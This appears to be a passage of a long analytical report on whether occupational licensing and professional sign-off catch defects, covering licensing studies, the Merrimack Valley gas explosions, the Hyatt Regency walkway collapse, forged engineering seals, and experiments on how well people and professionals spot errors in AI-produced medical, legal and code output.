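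Patients stayed 11 per cent longer when a nurse practitioner treated them, their emergency care cost 7 per cent more, and they were 20 per cent more likely to have a preventable hospital stay within 30 days. The study found no clear effect on the death rate, but its results were consistent with anything from a decrease of 0.34 percentage points to an increase of 0.11. A simple comparison of the two groups' patients would have shown lower costs and fewer preventable hospital stays with nurse practitioners, because departments sent them healthier patients.

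Nurse practitioners ordered more scans and asked for more formal consultations. The gaps in cost and length of stay were smaller for less complicated patients, and the gaps in some outcomes narrowed with experience. Chan and Chen estimate that sending a quarter of all emergency patients to nurse practitioners would cost the agency $129 million a year, even after accounting for their lower wages. Sending them only the least complex quarter of cases would cost about a fifth as much.

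The American Medical Association, which represents doctors, publicised the averages in *Nurse practitioners' care linked to 11% longer stays in the ED*. Performance varies more within each profession than between the two. In up to 38 per cent of randomly chosen pairs of a doctor and a nurse practitioner, the nurse practitioner performs better. A credential is therefore much less informative about the individual who signs than about the group.

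This study compares doctors with unsupervised nurses, not the same nurses with and without supervision, so it cannot show what a doctor's oversight contributed. Chan and Chen cite a study by Janet Currie and Zhang of primary care in the same health system, using data mostly from before nurses gained independence. It found that nurse practitioners and physician assistants may do no worse than doctors. Supervision might explain the difference between the two studies' results, but so might the easier cases in primary care.

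### Studies that found little or no gain

In home improvement, stricter licensing raised prices without making customers happier. *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2020) analysed more than a million requests on a website where tradespeople bid for jobs. The site took a few days to verify a licence before displaying a badge, which made it possible to test whether the badge itself won more work. The badge had no detectable effect, whereas a first customer review did. In the paper's survey of recent buyers of such services, fewer than 1 per cent named the licence among their top three reasons for choosing someone.

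Across states, stricter rules went with fewer bids and higher prices, but not with better ratings or more repeat use of the site. Farronato and colleagues reach the same conclusion in the 2024 version of the study. They caution that ratings do not capture defects that customers cannot see, harm to other people, or rare but costly mistakes. For example, a customer might give five stars without knowing that the wiring behind a neat wall is dangerous.

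Electricians are the most awkward case for supporters of licensing, though the evidence is weak. Farronato and colleagues list a 1981 study by Sidney Carroll and Robert Gaston among those that found no benefit, or a worse result, from stricter rules for electricians. Critics of licensing often cite it for a link between strict rules, fewer electricians and more deaths by electrocution, presumably because more people did their own wiring. That explanation is plausible, but Carroll and Gaston compared different states and did not follow them before and after a change in the law, so older houses or different habits could explain the pattern.

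*Occupational Licensing of Social Services and Nursing Home Quality* (Bowblis and Smith, 2021) compares nursing homes on either side of a cut-off in federal law. Homes with 121 or more beds must employ a qualified social worker, and slightly smaller ones need not. Homes just above the cut-off had about 10 per cent more qualified social workers, mostly in place of unlicensed staff, but their care was no better. The estimate is fairly precise, and implies that shifting 10 percentage points of staffing from unlicensed staff to qualified social workers would reduce the chance of a citation for poor social services by at most 0.2 percentage points.

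Many states raised the college requirement for accountants from 120 to 150 credit hours. John Barrios found that this had no effect on how quickly accountants were promoted or how long they stayed at a firm. Neither outcome would reveal an audit error that investors discovered years later.

The Barrios result appears in the Institute for Justice's *Appendix C*, which is a useful index to this literature, although the institute litigates against licensing. Of the 29 studies listed, the institute classes 12 as finding no effect, nine as mixed, five as positive and three as negative. Thirteen of the 29 concern teachers or estate agents. Others use judges' scores for florists or Tripadvisor ratings for tour guides. Only four use death rates, and no study in the table covers engineers, architects or lawyers.

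The Institute for Justice nevertheless concludes from its own research and earlier work that "licensing does not promote safe, quality service". Its new data compare businesses on either side of state borders in six trades, including barbers, manicurists and locksmiths (*Appendix A*). This is reasonable evidence against licensing manicurists, but weak evidence about licensing people who design beams or set drug doses.

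### Why the results differ

Licensing can prevent more harm when mistakes are common and severe. In the years that Anderson and colleagues studied, about one American birth in 150 killed the mother, and clean hands prevented some maternal deaths. House painters seldom cause their customers serious harm, whatever the licensing rules. The emergency department results fit this pattern, since the gap between doctors and nurses was larger in harder cases.

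Quality is also easier to judge in some trades than in others. Law and Kim found that early licensing was strictest for doctors, dentists and vets, whom ordinary people hire directly and whose errors can be catastrophic. Where customers can judge the result, reviews may provide much of the protection a licence would, so a study that measures customer satisfaction will probably find no benefit from licensing. Such a study would also miss any benefit in trades where customers can't judge the result.

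What a licensing rule requires matters as much as how strict it is. Midwives learned to prevent the infections that were killing their patients, whereas accountants had to complete another 30 hours of college credit. The Chilean exam falls in between. It tests medical knowledge that predicts patients' survival, but its pass mark screens out only some of the weaker candidates.

The starting points also differed, since midwives went from no regulation to some, while nursing homes already had licensed nurses and government inspectors. In their summary for the Cato Institute, Bowblis and Smith say that a small change in a regulated industry may have less effect than a complete overhaul, and that licensing may work better where nothing else controls quality. When lay people make something with AI and use it without any outside check, their situation is closer to the midwives' than to the accountants'.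 The comparison is limited because the midwives' licence came with training, and requiring a signature on an AI-made plan would not teach its maker anything.

### Permission to practise and approval of the work

Nearly all of these studies examine rules about who may practise, and hardly any examine requirements that someone approve a particular piece of work. They mainly provide evidence about the defect rate in the formula for released defects, and little about how much work reviewers look at or how many of the defects they catch.

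The closest evidence concerns doctors' control over other clinicians. Where only doctors may prescribe controlled drugs, a doctor must approve each prescription. Kleiner and colleagues found no benefit from this rule on their broad measures. Anderson and colleagues describe a 2017 study, by Sara Markowitz and others, of states that require nurse-midwives to work under a doctor's supervision. Supervision did not improve birth weight, length of pregnancy or the rate of birth injuries, and it made caesarean sections more likely. But a doctor can supervise a practice without examining each patient, so the midwife study is only an indirect test of sign-off.

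Building exemptions could provide a better test. Where a state requires an engineer's seal only above a certain floor area, researchers could compare defects in houses just below and just above the limit, much as Bowblis and Smith compared nursing homes on either side of 121 beds. A new study would need inspection records for both groups and would have to check whether owners shrink their plans to avoid paying an engineer.

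## Engineering cases: seals that were missing, unread or forged

Accident investigators can trace one defect from the drawing to the disaster and identify the people who could have stopped it, which the licensing studies cannot do. In the 2018 gas explosions in the Merrimack Valley, Massachusetts, the law required no engineer's seal on the plans. At the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, where two walkways collapsed in 1981, the structural drawings carried a seal, but nobody had done the critical calculation.

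### Merrimack Valley, 2018: no seal required

On 13 September 2018, gas at far too high a pressure flowed into homes in Lawrence, Andover and North Andover, Massachusetts. The resulting fires and explosions killed an 18-year-old, sent 22 people to hospital and damaged 131 buildings. Officials asked more than 50,000 people to leave. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates pipeline accidents, traced the accident to a routine pipe replacement. Its report, *Overpressurization of Natural Gas Distribution System, Explosions, and Fires in Merrimack Valley* (2019), is the fullest account.

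Columbia Gas of Massachusetts, a subsidiary of the utility group NiSource, ran a low-pressure network with cast-iron mains from the early 1900s. Gas reached 14 regulator stations at about 75 pounds per square inch (psi), and each station cut the pressure to about 0.5 psi, low enough for stoves and boilers. Houses on a network like this have no pressure regulator of their own, so a failure at one station can affect every customer.

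Each station had two regulators in a row, the second as a backup. A small pipe called a sensing line connected each regulator to the main, so that the regulator opened wider when pressure in the main fell and closed when it rose. The accident happened in five steps:

1. In 2016 the company laid a plastic main to replace a cast-iron one on South Union Street in Lawrence, and connected the two. The sensing lines of the nearby Winthrop Avenue station stayed on the cast-iron main. This did no harm while gas could pass between the mains, because both were at the same pressure.
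2. City paving restrictions held up the work for more than a year. In 2018 crews began connecting the side streets to the plastic main so that the company could abandon the old one.
3. Shortly before 4 p.m. on 13 September, a crew half a mile from the station closed the valves on a bypass pipe between the two mains and cut it.
4. The isolated cast-iron main lost pressure. Both regulators still took their readings from it, so both responded as they would to a pressure drop across the network, and opened fully.
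5. High-pressure gas poured into the plastic main and on into people's homes, where most of the damage came from fires that gas appliances started. At 5:19 p.m., some 50 minutes after a technician had isolated the station, a gauge at one house still read 2.5 psi, about five times the normal pressure.

The backup regulator gave no protection because it depended on the same abandoned pipe as the first. The defect was in the plan, which had no step for moving the sensing lines. The crew had followed its instructions exactly, and the regulators worked as designed.

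### Who approved the plan

The field engineer who wrote the plan had no licence. He had graduated in mechanical engineering in 2014, had about a year's experience when he took on the project, and did not yet have enough to sit the licensing exam. He worked largely from a digital map that did not show sensing lines. The company had trained him on sensing lines, and a 2015 company notice warned that a regulator cut off from its sensing line could cause a catastrophe. But the notice's rules covered only digging within 25 feet of a station, and this crew was more than 2,000 feet away.

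The measurement and regulation department, which looked after the regulators, knew far more. Its two technicians in the Lawrence area had over 45 years of experience between them, and its staff kept books in their vehicles with diagrams of where the sensing lines ran. The company's review form made the department's signature optional. The project engineer decided whether to involve the department, and no one from it signed.

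Some people outside the department also knew that the lines had to move, but nobody wrote a work order for it. In October 2016 the construction leader emailed the department that his crew would eventually move them. He signed reviews of the project before and after that email without objecting that the plan left the step out. The recipient later left the company, and by 2018 nearly all the project's staff had changed. The field engineer stated in an affidavit that he had raised the sensing lines with the department and afterward thought his own department had nothing more to do.

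The field engineer's supervisor, who oversaw nine engineers, and the director of field engineering also signed off on the project. Both were licensed engineers, and both told investigators that they had not checked each step. The director said that he reviewed projects at a higher level, particularly routine ones, and he considered that day's work routine. Neither was in responsible charge of the design, and neither had to stamp anything, because Massachusetts exempted utilities from the seal requirement and the company did not impose one of its own.

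The plan therefore had several approvals, including two from people with the right credential. It lacked a licensed person who had supervised the design and would answer for all of it.

### Whether a seal would have caught the omission

Two months after the accident, the NTSB's *Natural Gas Distribution System Project Development and Review* (2018) concluded that a review by every department, together with a licensed engineer's seal, "would likely have identified the omission". This is the judgement of experienced investigators, but nobody has tested it. Researchers could do so by giving the original plans to licensed engineers who had not heard of the accident and counting how many asked about the sensing lines.

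The judgement also combines two remedies, and the review by every department seems the more promising, because people who worked with sensing lines every day would have seen the plan. A licensed engineer from outside would have had to think of the lines unprompted, since the drawings did not show them.

In its final report, the NTSB was more cautious about seals. It gave the probable cause as weak engineering management and listed the network's poor protection against excess pressure as a contributing factor, without mentioning the missing seal in either statement. It found that a stamp "would illustrate" that a qualified person had approved the plans, which is a weaker claim than saying that this person would have found the mistake.

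The best argument for the seal is that the licensed supervisor, as the engineer in responsible charge, would have had to supervise the whole design rather than take a high-level look. He would then have had more reason to ask how the station would measure pressure once the old main was gone. The argument against is that he had first joined the company in 1984 and already had the job of overseeing the work. If the company had asked him to stamp every plan without giving him more time, he might have stamped this one too.

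An engineer's seal on the plans would have done little to prevent most earlier accidents of this kind. The NTSB described seven cases since 1969 in which high-pressure gas had entered a low-pressure network. In El Paso in 1977, almost exactly as in Merrimack Valley, a crew replacing a cast-iron main isolated the section that held the sensing lines. In three other cases, workers made a mistake on the job, such as opening the wrong valve. In the remaining three, a bulldozer, a backhoe and a broken water main damaged the equipment. The NTSB therefore also asked the federal pipeline regulator to require protection that a single error or broken part could not defeat, which would have helped in every case.

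Simpler precautions might also have prevented the accident. The NTSB reported in 2018 that until about four years earlier, Columbia Gas had required a technician to watch the pressure during this kind of work. NiSource denied that such a policy had existed, and investigators found no document proving that it had. On the day of the accident, the crew saw the pressure rise on its gauge, but nobody was at the station to shut off the gas.

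### What the states, the industry and Congress did

In November 2018 the NTSB asked Massachusetts to end its exemption. In October 2019 it wrote to the governors of 31 more states with the same request (NTSB, 2019). It later corrected the number of states with an exemption to 34. Hamilton's count of utility exemptions was much lower, probably because the NTSB included general industry exemptions that also cover gas projects. In CBS News' *NTSB Recommends Stronger Gas Regulations After Merrimack Valley Explosions*, one official complained that every state requires a licence to cut hair, but most let people design a gas system without one.

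Massachusetts acted within seven weeks, with a law signed on 31 December 2018 that requires an engineer's stamp on gas plans that "could pose a material risk to public safety". The law leaves the state's Department of Public Utilities to decide which plans those are, and the department took until September 2021 to finish its rules, according to ACEC/MA, a Massachusetts association of engineering companies. Under the rules, a gas company must keep the stamped documents for as long as the pipe is in use and for at least five years after abandoning it, so investigators of a future accident should be able to find out who approved the work.

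Virginia followed in April 2020 with a narrower law. It keeps the exemption but requires an assessment of each gas pipeline project, and a licensed engineer must be in responsible charge of any that poses a material risk, according to the NSPE's *Old Dominion Enacts Law on PEs and Pipeline Safety* (2020). The gas industry accepted that wording. New York's senate passed a similar bill in May 2019, and the NSPE's *New York Lawmakers Aim to End PE Exemption* (2020) reported that both chambers would take it up again in January 2020.

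All these measures depend on somebody recognising a risky project in advance. NiSource now requires a seal on plans that involve a temporary bypass, a change of pressure or more than two connections to a replacement main, but not on standard extensions. The South Union Street project would have needed a seal under these criteria, since it had a bypass and more than a dozen connections. But NiSource wrote them after the accident, and before it the company's director of field engineering thought the work was routine.

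According to Hamilton (2019), in *NSPE's Work Continues on Pipeline Safety*, gas companies' main objections to the seal were that there were too few licensed engineers and that an outside engineer would know less about their networks than the unlicensed engineers they already employed. The American Gas Association argued that a licence cannot replace experience of gas systems. APGA (2019), which represents publicly owned gas utilities, agreed that people with the right knowledge should approve construction drawings, but disagreed that a licence was the only way to establish who has it.

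Merrimack Valley gives this second objection some support, because technicians had the most useful knowledge. Hamilton answered that companies could help their existing engineers finish qualifying, which would combine the licence with local experience. This would take time and money, but it meets the objection better than hiring outsiders to stamp drawings. The NSPE also accepts that licensing every engineer would not prevent every accident, and that unlicensed engineers are not necessarily incompetent.

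In 2019, the sponsor of a bill in Congress to require licensed review dropped that clause, which some lawmakers had considered an unnecessary burden on business, to win votes for a larger pipeline bill. The pipeline law that Congress passed in 2020 led instead to technical requirements, which the federal regulator proposed in 2023. *The Distribution Rule Advances* (Speicher, 2026) lists them: new or altered stations on low-pressure networks would need a second form of protection against excess pressure, companies would have to keep reliable records of where their sensing lines run, and a qualified person would have to monitor the pressure during risky construction. That person would need training for the task under federal pipeline rules, which the 2018 crew had, but not an engineering license. An advisory committee backed the core proposals in May 2026. ITS (2026), a training company, reports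 an industry official's estimate that the final rule will appear in the second quarter of 2027, more than eight years after the explosions.

State seal laws have spread, but explosions on this scale are too rare for the kind of before-and-after comparison that economists have made for midwives. Smaller incidents might work better. NiSource alone had four cases of excess pressure and one near miss in the 15 years before Merrimack Valley. Debris in a valve or regulator caused two of the four cases, though, so researchers would have to separate design errors from other causes.

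### The Hyatt Regency, 1981: sealed without the calculation

On 17 July 1981, two walkways collapsed onto a crowd gathered for a dance in the lobby of the Hyatt Regency in Kansas City, Missouri, killing 114 people and injuring more than 200. The walkways crossed the lobby one above the other, at the second and fourth floors, and both hung from the ceiling on steel rods. The upper one tore away from its rods and fell with the lower one.

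In the original drawings, each rod ran in one piece from the ceiling, through a beam of the upper walkway and down to the lower one. A nut under each beam held up that walkway. If each walkway put a load P on each rod, the nut under each beam carried P, and the top part of the rod carried both loads, or 2P.

To put a nut halfway up such a long rod, the steel company would have had to cut a screw thread along much of its length. It used two shorter rods instead, one running from the ceiling to the upper beam and the other from the upper beam to the lower walkway. The top rod still carried 2P, so anyone who checked only the rods would have found no difference. But the lower walkway now hung from the upper beam, so the nut under that beam had to hold both walkways, and its load doubled from P to 2P.

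The National Bureau of Standards, the federal laboratory that investigated, estimated P at about 20,000 pounds under the crowd load specified in the building code. With the code's required safety margin, the connection should have been able to hold about 34,000 pounds, but it could hold only about 20,000, roughly 60 per cent of that.

| Design | Load on the upper nut | Strength the code required | Share of that strength the connection had |
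|---|---|---|---|
| One continuous rod | about 20,000 lb | about 34,000 lb | about 60% |
| Two shorter rods | about 41,000 lb | about 68,000 lb | about 30% |

The original design already violated the building code, and the change removed what little capacity it had. The walkways fell under a much smaller crowd than the code required them to hold.

Jack Gillum, the head of the structural engineering firm, had sealed the structural drawings, and Daniel Duncan managed the project for him. Nobody at the firm calculated the strength of that connection, either as first drawn or after the change. When the steel company sent in its detailed drawings, a technician at the firm asked Duncan about the switch to two rods, and Duncan replied that it was basically the same idea. The firm returned the drawings with its review stamp.

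The engineers argued that fabricators customarily designed connections like this one, but Missouri's licensing authorities rejected that defence. A hearing commissioner found the two men grossly negligent in 1985, the state board revoked their licences, and a state appeals court upheld the result in 1988. In the court's view, an engineer could not hand responsibility for a sealed design to someone else.

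The sign-off at the Hyatt Regency provided accountability, because the authorities knew whose design it was and could end his right to practise in the state. It failed as a second look at the design, although someone had asked the right question. The seal and the stamp may even have made matters worse, because they gave the steel company reason to believe the engineers had checked the connection, while the engineers believed that was the steel company's job. An engineer who seals drawings produced by an AI system can make the same mistake of assuming the other party did the checking, but the software has no duty to check anything.

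### Forged and stolen seals

Someone can also use an engineer's seal without the engineer's knowledge, as in the Oklahoma permit application that used a former employee's seal. Engineering boards in Maryland, Oklahoma, Florida and Alabama have raised concerns about stolen seals or design work from online freelancers, and a national working group is looking at fraudulent seals. The boards attribute these problems mainly to online marketplaces and copied files, not AI.

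A seal that is only an image is easy to copy. Engineers send plans to clients, contractors and permit offices as ordinary electronic documents, and anyone who has one can paste its stamp onto another drawing. A customer who hires a cheap designer through a website may never learn that the engineer named on the plans has not seen them. AI could make this fraud easier by producing plausible drawings to put the stolen stamp on, but that is a prediction, and the boards have not reported AI as a cause.

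Boards recommend digital signatures as a remedy. Signing software computes a short code from the file's entire contents and encrypts it with a private key only the engineer holds. The permit office's software decrypts the code with a matching public key, computes it again from the file it received, and compares the two. If someone has altered a single dimension or moved the seal to another document, the codes will not match. A certificate from a trusted company links the key to a named person.

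A digital signature protects against copying much better than a picture of a seal does, provided that the permit office checks the signature and rejects plans without one. Printing the drawing removes this protection. A digital signature also doesn't stop an engineer from selling the use of a genuine signature or signing without reading, so it would not have prevented the Hyatt Regency collapse.

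### Plans that lay people draw with AI

There are few documented cases of lay people submitting AI-drawn building plans or building from them, and no accident investigation comparable to these two has traced a collapse to such a plan. The Idaho board's letter describes AI-generated plans but does not show how many came from people without a licence, or whether anyone built from them.

The small number of documented cases is weak evidence that the practice is rare or safe. Permit applicants generally have to say who prepared a plan, but not what software that person used, and people who build without a permit leave no permit file. When a reviewer sends back a faulty plan and the owner corrects it, nobody outside the permit office normally hears about it. An undersized beam may sag for years before anyone investigates, and by then the owner may have sold the house.

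When a homeowner does apply for a permit, the usual American process gives two further chances to catch a mistake. A plan reviewer checks the drawings against the building code, including its framing tables and its rules on the size of bedroom escape windows and the distance to the property line. Inspectors then visit the site at set stages, typically to look at the foundation trenches before the concrete is poured, and at the framing, wiring and pipes before plasterboard covers them.

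These checks are good at finding errors that are visible on the page or on the site. A reviewer can see from the table that a beam is too small for its span. It is harder to notice that the designer forgot the beam also holds up part of the roof, because this means working out how loads travel through the whole house. Inspectors mostly compare the building with the approved plan, so they may treat an error the reviewer missed as correct. Merrimack Valley was a failure of this kind, because the plan did not show the sensing lines and no one reading it could see that a step was missing.

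The model residential code that most states have adopted in some form generally requires no permit for small sheds or for retaining walls up to four feet high, measured from the bottom of the footing. An AI system may be the owner's only source of design advice on these jobs, though they are exempt because a failure usually does limited damage.

A useful study would need the files that permit offices already keep. Researchers could ask applicants how they made their plans, then compare how many corrections reviewers required on AI-made plans, plans that owners drew by hand and plans from licensed designers. They would have to compare buildings of similar difficulty, since owners who use AI may attempt more ambitious projects.

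### The profession's rule for its own members

Engineering bodies agree that licence holders may use AI but must answer for the result. The American Society of Civil Engineers takes this position in its Policy Statement 573, as do a June 2026 article from NCEES and a May 2026 guideline from the engineering regulator in the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador. The Texas and Idaho boards have told their licensees the same.

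The rule keeps a named person responsible for the work, which is useful, as the Missouri case showed, but it does not settle how much checking is enough. Gillum was answerable for the Hyatt Regency drawings from the day he sealed them, yet no one at his firm calculated the strength of the connection. To avoid repeating his mistake, a firm could refuse to seal drawings without a written calculation for every connection that holds up a floor, whoever or whatever drew it. Of the boards' rules, North Carolina's comes closest to this, since it requires engineers to be able to reproduce an AI result without the AI.

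## Experiments: who catches the errors in AI-produced work

Making an engineer responsible for AI output protects the public only if the engineer can tell when the output is wrong. Researchers measure the reviewer's catch rate, r in the formula for released defects, by counting how many people object to known errors, often ones the researchers planted. Careful researchers also count false alarms, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error without distinguishing good work from bad.

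Many of these experiments test for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, which researchers first described in aviation. The results depend partly on the AI system and partly on the person. Because a maker may replace its AI system within months, an old model's mistakes are weak evidence about today's AI. People change more slowly, so readers may well keep missing such mistakes.

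### Members of the public with medical questions

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a trial led by the University of Oxford, tested whether ordinary people could get good medical guidance from a chatbot. The trial recruited 1,298 British adults between August and October 2024. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and agreed on the best response to each on a five-step scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

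The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. One group used OpenAI's GPT-4o, one used Meta's Llama 3, and one used Cohere's Command R+. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or their own knowledge. Each group produced 600 answers.

When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases and chose the best response in 56.3 per cent. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the best response in fewer than 44.2 per cent. The control group chose the best response about as often as the people using the models, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher.

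Much of the loss happened during the conversation. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66 to 73 per cent of chats. In 16 of the 30 chats the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out information the model needed. The models were also inconsistent. Two users described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

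The rest of the loss came afterwards, when users ignored or forgot correct suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per chat, and 34.0 per cent of those were on the doctors' lists. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 38.7 per cent were on the lists. That is only slightly better than picking at random from the models' suggestions, so users could barely tell the good suggestions from the bad ones.

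OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 and then GPT-6 models. A newer model would probably choose the best response more often than 56 per cent of the time, and might ask about symptoms that the user had left out. It would have little room to improve at naming conditions from a full description, because the older models already did that almost perfectly. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but say it is unclear whether real users would benefit. When they replaced the human participants with AI-simulated patients, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 per cent of the time, far more often than the people did. A company that tests a medical chatbot only on simulated patients may therefore think it safer than it is.

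Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, asked people to judge particular answers, which the trial did not. They showed 115 people, mostly in Germany, Britain and Switzerland, 15 short exchanges between a patient and a chatbot, five of which contained inaccurate advice. Across those five, participants called the advice inaccurate 58 per cent of the time and accurate 23 per cent of the time, and were neutral otherwise. They called good advice inaccurate 14 per cent of the time.

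The participants could therefore tell good advice from bad to some extent, but they did worst where it mattered a great deal. Only 42 per cent objected to the bad advice about chest pain, and the same share to the bad advice about a headache with disturbed vision, compared with 77 per cent for heartburn. People who felt more confident about understanding health information did not trust the chatbot detectably more or less than others did. The survey may overstate how often people notice bad advice, since it asked participants outright whether each answer was accurate, and people using a chatbot at home may never ask themselves that. Also, Denecke and Gabarron decided which answers counted as inaccurate, rather than practising clinicians.

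Readers in an older experiment were worse at telling good answers from bad. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, took 150 questions that patients had asked doctors on a website and had GPT-3, a 2020 model, answer them too. Four physicians judged 44 per cent of GPT-3's answers to be low in accuracy, a category that included answers they merely doubted. Lay readers considered 87 per cent of these low-accuracy answers valid, compared with 81 per cent of the doctors' answers. They also did no better than chance at guessing whether a doctor or the AI had written an answer. Current models give far fewer bad answers than GPT-3 did, but readers who cannot recognise a bad answer are still exposed to those that remain.

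### Legal advice

Lay people seem to find AI legal advice persuasive too. In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) collected answers to 18 questions about British traffic, planning and property law from ChatGPT-4o and from lawyers. In the first of three experiments, participants rated from 1 to 9 how confident they would feel acting on each answer. When they did not know who had written it, they gave ChatGPT an average of 7.23 and the lawyers 6.74. A second group showed the same preference, but less strongly. When participants knew who had written each answer, the two scores were almost equal. In the third experiment, new participants did better than chance at telling the AI's answers from the lawyers'.

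These experiments measured confidence, not whether the advice was right, and the two can differ. In one question, a council had rejected someone's plan for a metal fence and told them to build a plain timber one. ChatGPT accepted the council's position and advised complying. The lawyer replied that a fence within the height limits needs no planning permission, whatever its colour or material, unless the property is a listed building or in a protected area. Someone who did not already know that rule would have no particular reason to prefer the lawyer's answer.

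Researchers have tried to help people judge AI answers by showing them more information. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested this with reasoning questions from the American law school admission test and an AI that answered only 60 per cent of them correctly. Of several kinds of help, an explanation written by a language model worked best. With it, people agreed with 89.2 per cent of the AI's correct answers but recovered from fewer than half (47.5 per cent) of its wrong ones.

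An earlier experiment with 308 people, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), found less benefit from explanations. Explanations made people rely more on the AI's answers, right or wrong, while links to sources reduced reliance on wrong answers. People also relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself. The type of question may explain the difference. An admission test question contains everything needed to check the reasoning, but the 2025 experiment used difficult factual questions, on which a fluent explanation can sound right to anyone who does not know the facts.

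### Noticing insecure code

A program can do everything its maker asked and still let a stranger read its data. In an experiment by Perry and colleagues, people who had help from an early OpenAI coding model wrote less secure code than people without it, and were more likely to believe their code was secure. Coding models have improved greatly since then, so recent experiments are a better guide.

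In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), participants wrote code for an encrypted connection and a login system, some with GitHub's Copilot assistant and some without. They knew that the researchers would assess security. No program in either group was fully secure, yet most participants expressed confidence in their work. On the encryption task, only one person using Copilot and three people without it acknowledged that their solution was insecure. On the login task, two people using Copilot and five without it did. Those differences could be due to chance. The experiment therefore gives little support to the idea that AI itself creates false confidence, since people without AI were also wrong about their own code.

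*From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) reports on 14 coding sessions with AI assistants. In only two sessions, the participant noticed a security issue that the task had not pointed out. One saw that a page for editing user profiles accepted any user number the browser sent, so anyone could change another person's profile. The other asked the AI whether there were any more security concerns and learned about attacks that overload a website with traffic. The remaining 12 participants either did not review the code for security or were satisfied with code that still had flaws.

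A complete beginner could use the same method as the person who asked the AI. They would need to know to ask about security, but not how to answer the question. Acting on the AI's answer may be harder. *From Prompting to Verification* (2026) surveyed non-developers, novice developers and professionals who vibe code. All three groups reported similar awareness of the limits of AI-written code, but they differed in their ability to address them. The survey relied on self-reports, so it may overstate how much the professionals check.

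### Doctors shown wrong advice

The most direct tests of professionals come from medicine. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half could consult unaltered recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, while the other half saw recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Both groups could ignore the AI and use conventional references.

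Doctors who saw the errors scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9 per cent for those who did not, and the gap was 14 points after adjustment. They named the correct leading diagnosis in 76.1 per cent of cases, against 90.5 per cent. If the whole gap in correct diagnoses came from the three altered cases, the errors led these doctors to miss the correct diagnosis in nearly three of every ten altered cases. The trial had no group working without AI, so it cannot show how many of those cases the doctors would have solved without it.

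All 60 doctors in the trial *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* received AI training before the trial compared those with and without access to AI. Because everyone was trained, the trial can't show whether the training helped. KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), the announcement of a research talk, nevertheless credits the training with the trial's gain of 27.5 percentage points. The gain is evidence that AI helps trained doctors, but it doesn't show that training makes doctors better at catching AI's errors.

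In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied when doctors change their minds. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 questions alone. They then saw an answer from an assistant built on Meta's Llama 4 Scout, with passages from the medical sources it cited, judged whether the sources supported the answer, and gave a final answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. After seeing the assistant's answers, they corrected 110 of their own and changed 23 from right to wrong.

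In 48 decisions, the doctor was right at first and the assistant was wrong. The doctor kept the right answer in 31, or 65 per cent. Doctors did so in 23 of the 25 cases where none of the cited sources seemed to support the wrong answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one did. These numbers are small, and doctors who already found the wrong answer convincing may have judged its sources more generously. Even so, the result complicates the finding that links to sources protect lay readers, because sources help only if the reader notices when a genuine passage does not prove the claim.

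Radiologists have been easier to mislead. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent. The researchers had made up the suggestions without an AI model, so the results show only how the radiologists responded to them.

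Other studies report much lower rates of automation bias, partly because they divide by all AI-assisted cases rather than only those where the AI was wrong. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists adopted a harmful mistake from a specialised image model in 12 of 5,264 AI-assisted readings, or 0.2 per cent. But the model was wrong in only 120 of those readings, so pathologists adopted its mistakes about one time in ten. That is still a good result for the pathologists, but the very low overall rate is due more to the model being right 98 per cent of the time.

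*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) also measured errors as a share of all AI-supported assessments. Medical experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples, and in 38 of 560 AI-supported assessments, about 7 per cent, wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgement. In 29 others, correct advice led them to fix a mistake, so on this measure the AI did slightly more harm than good. Under time pressure, the experts did not give in to wrong advice more often, but their answers were further from the truth when they did. This is a small piece of evidence that hurrying a reviewer can make missed errors larger without making them more common.

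Biased AI answers can mislead doctors even when the doctors are shown how the AI reached them. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians' answers often stayed the same or got worse after they saw a biased response, and showing them the model's reasoning did not reduce the bias.

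### Reviewers of code, teaching and legal work

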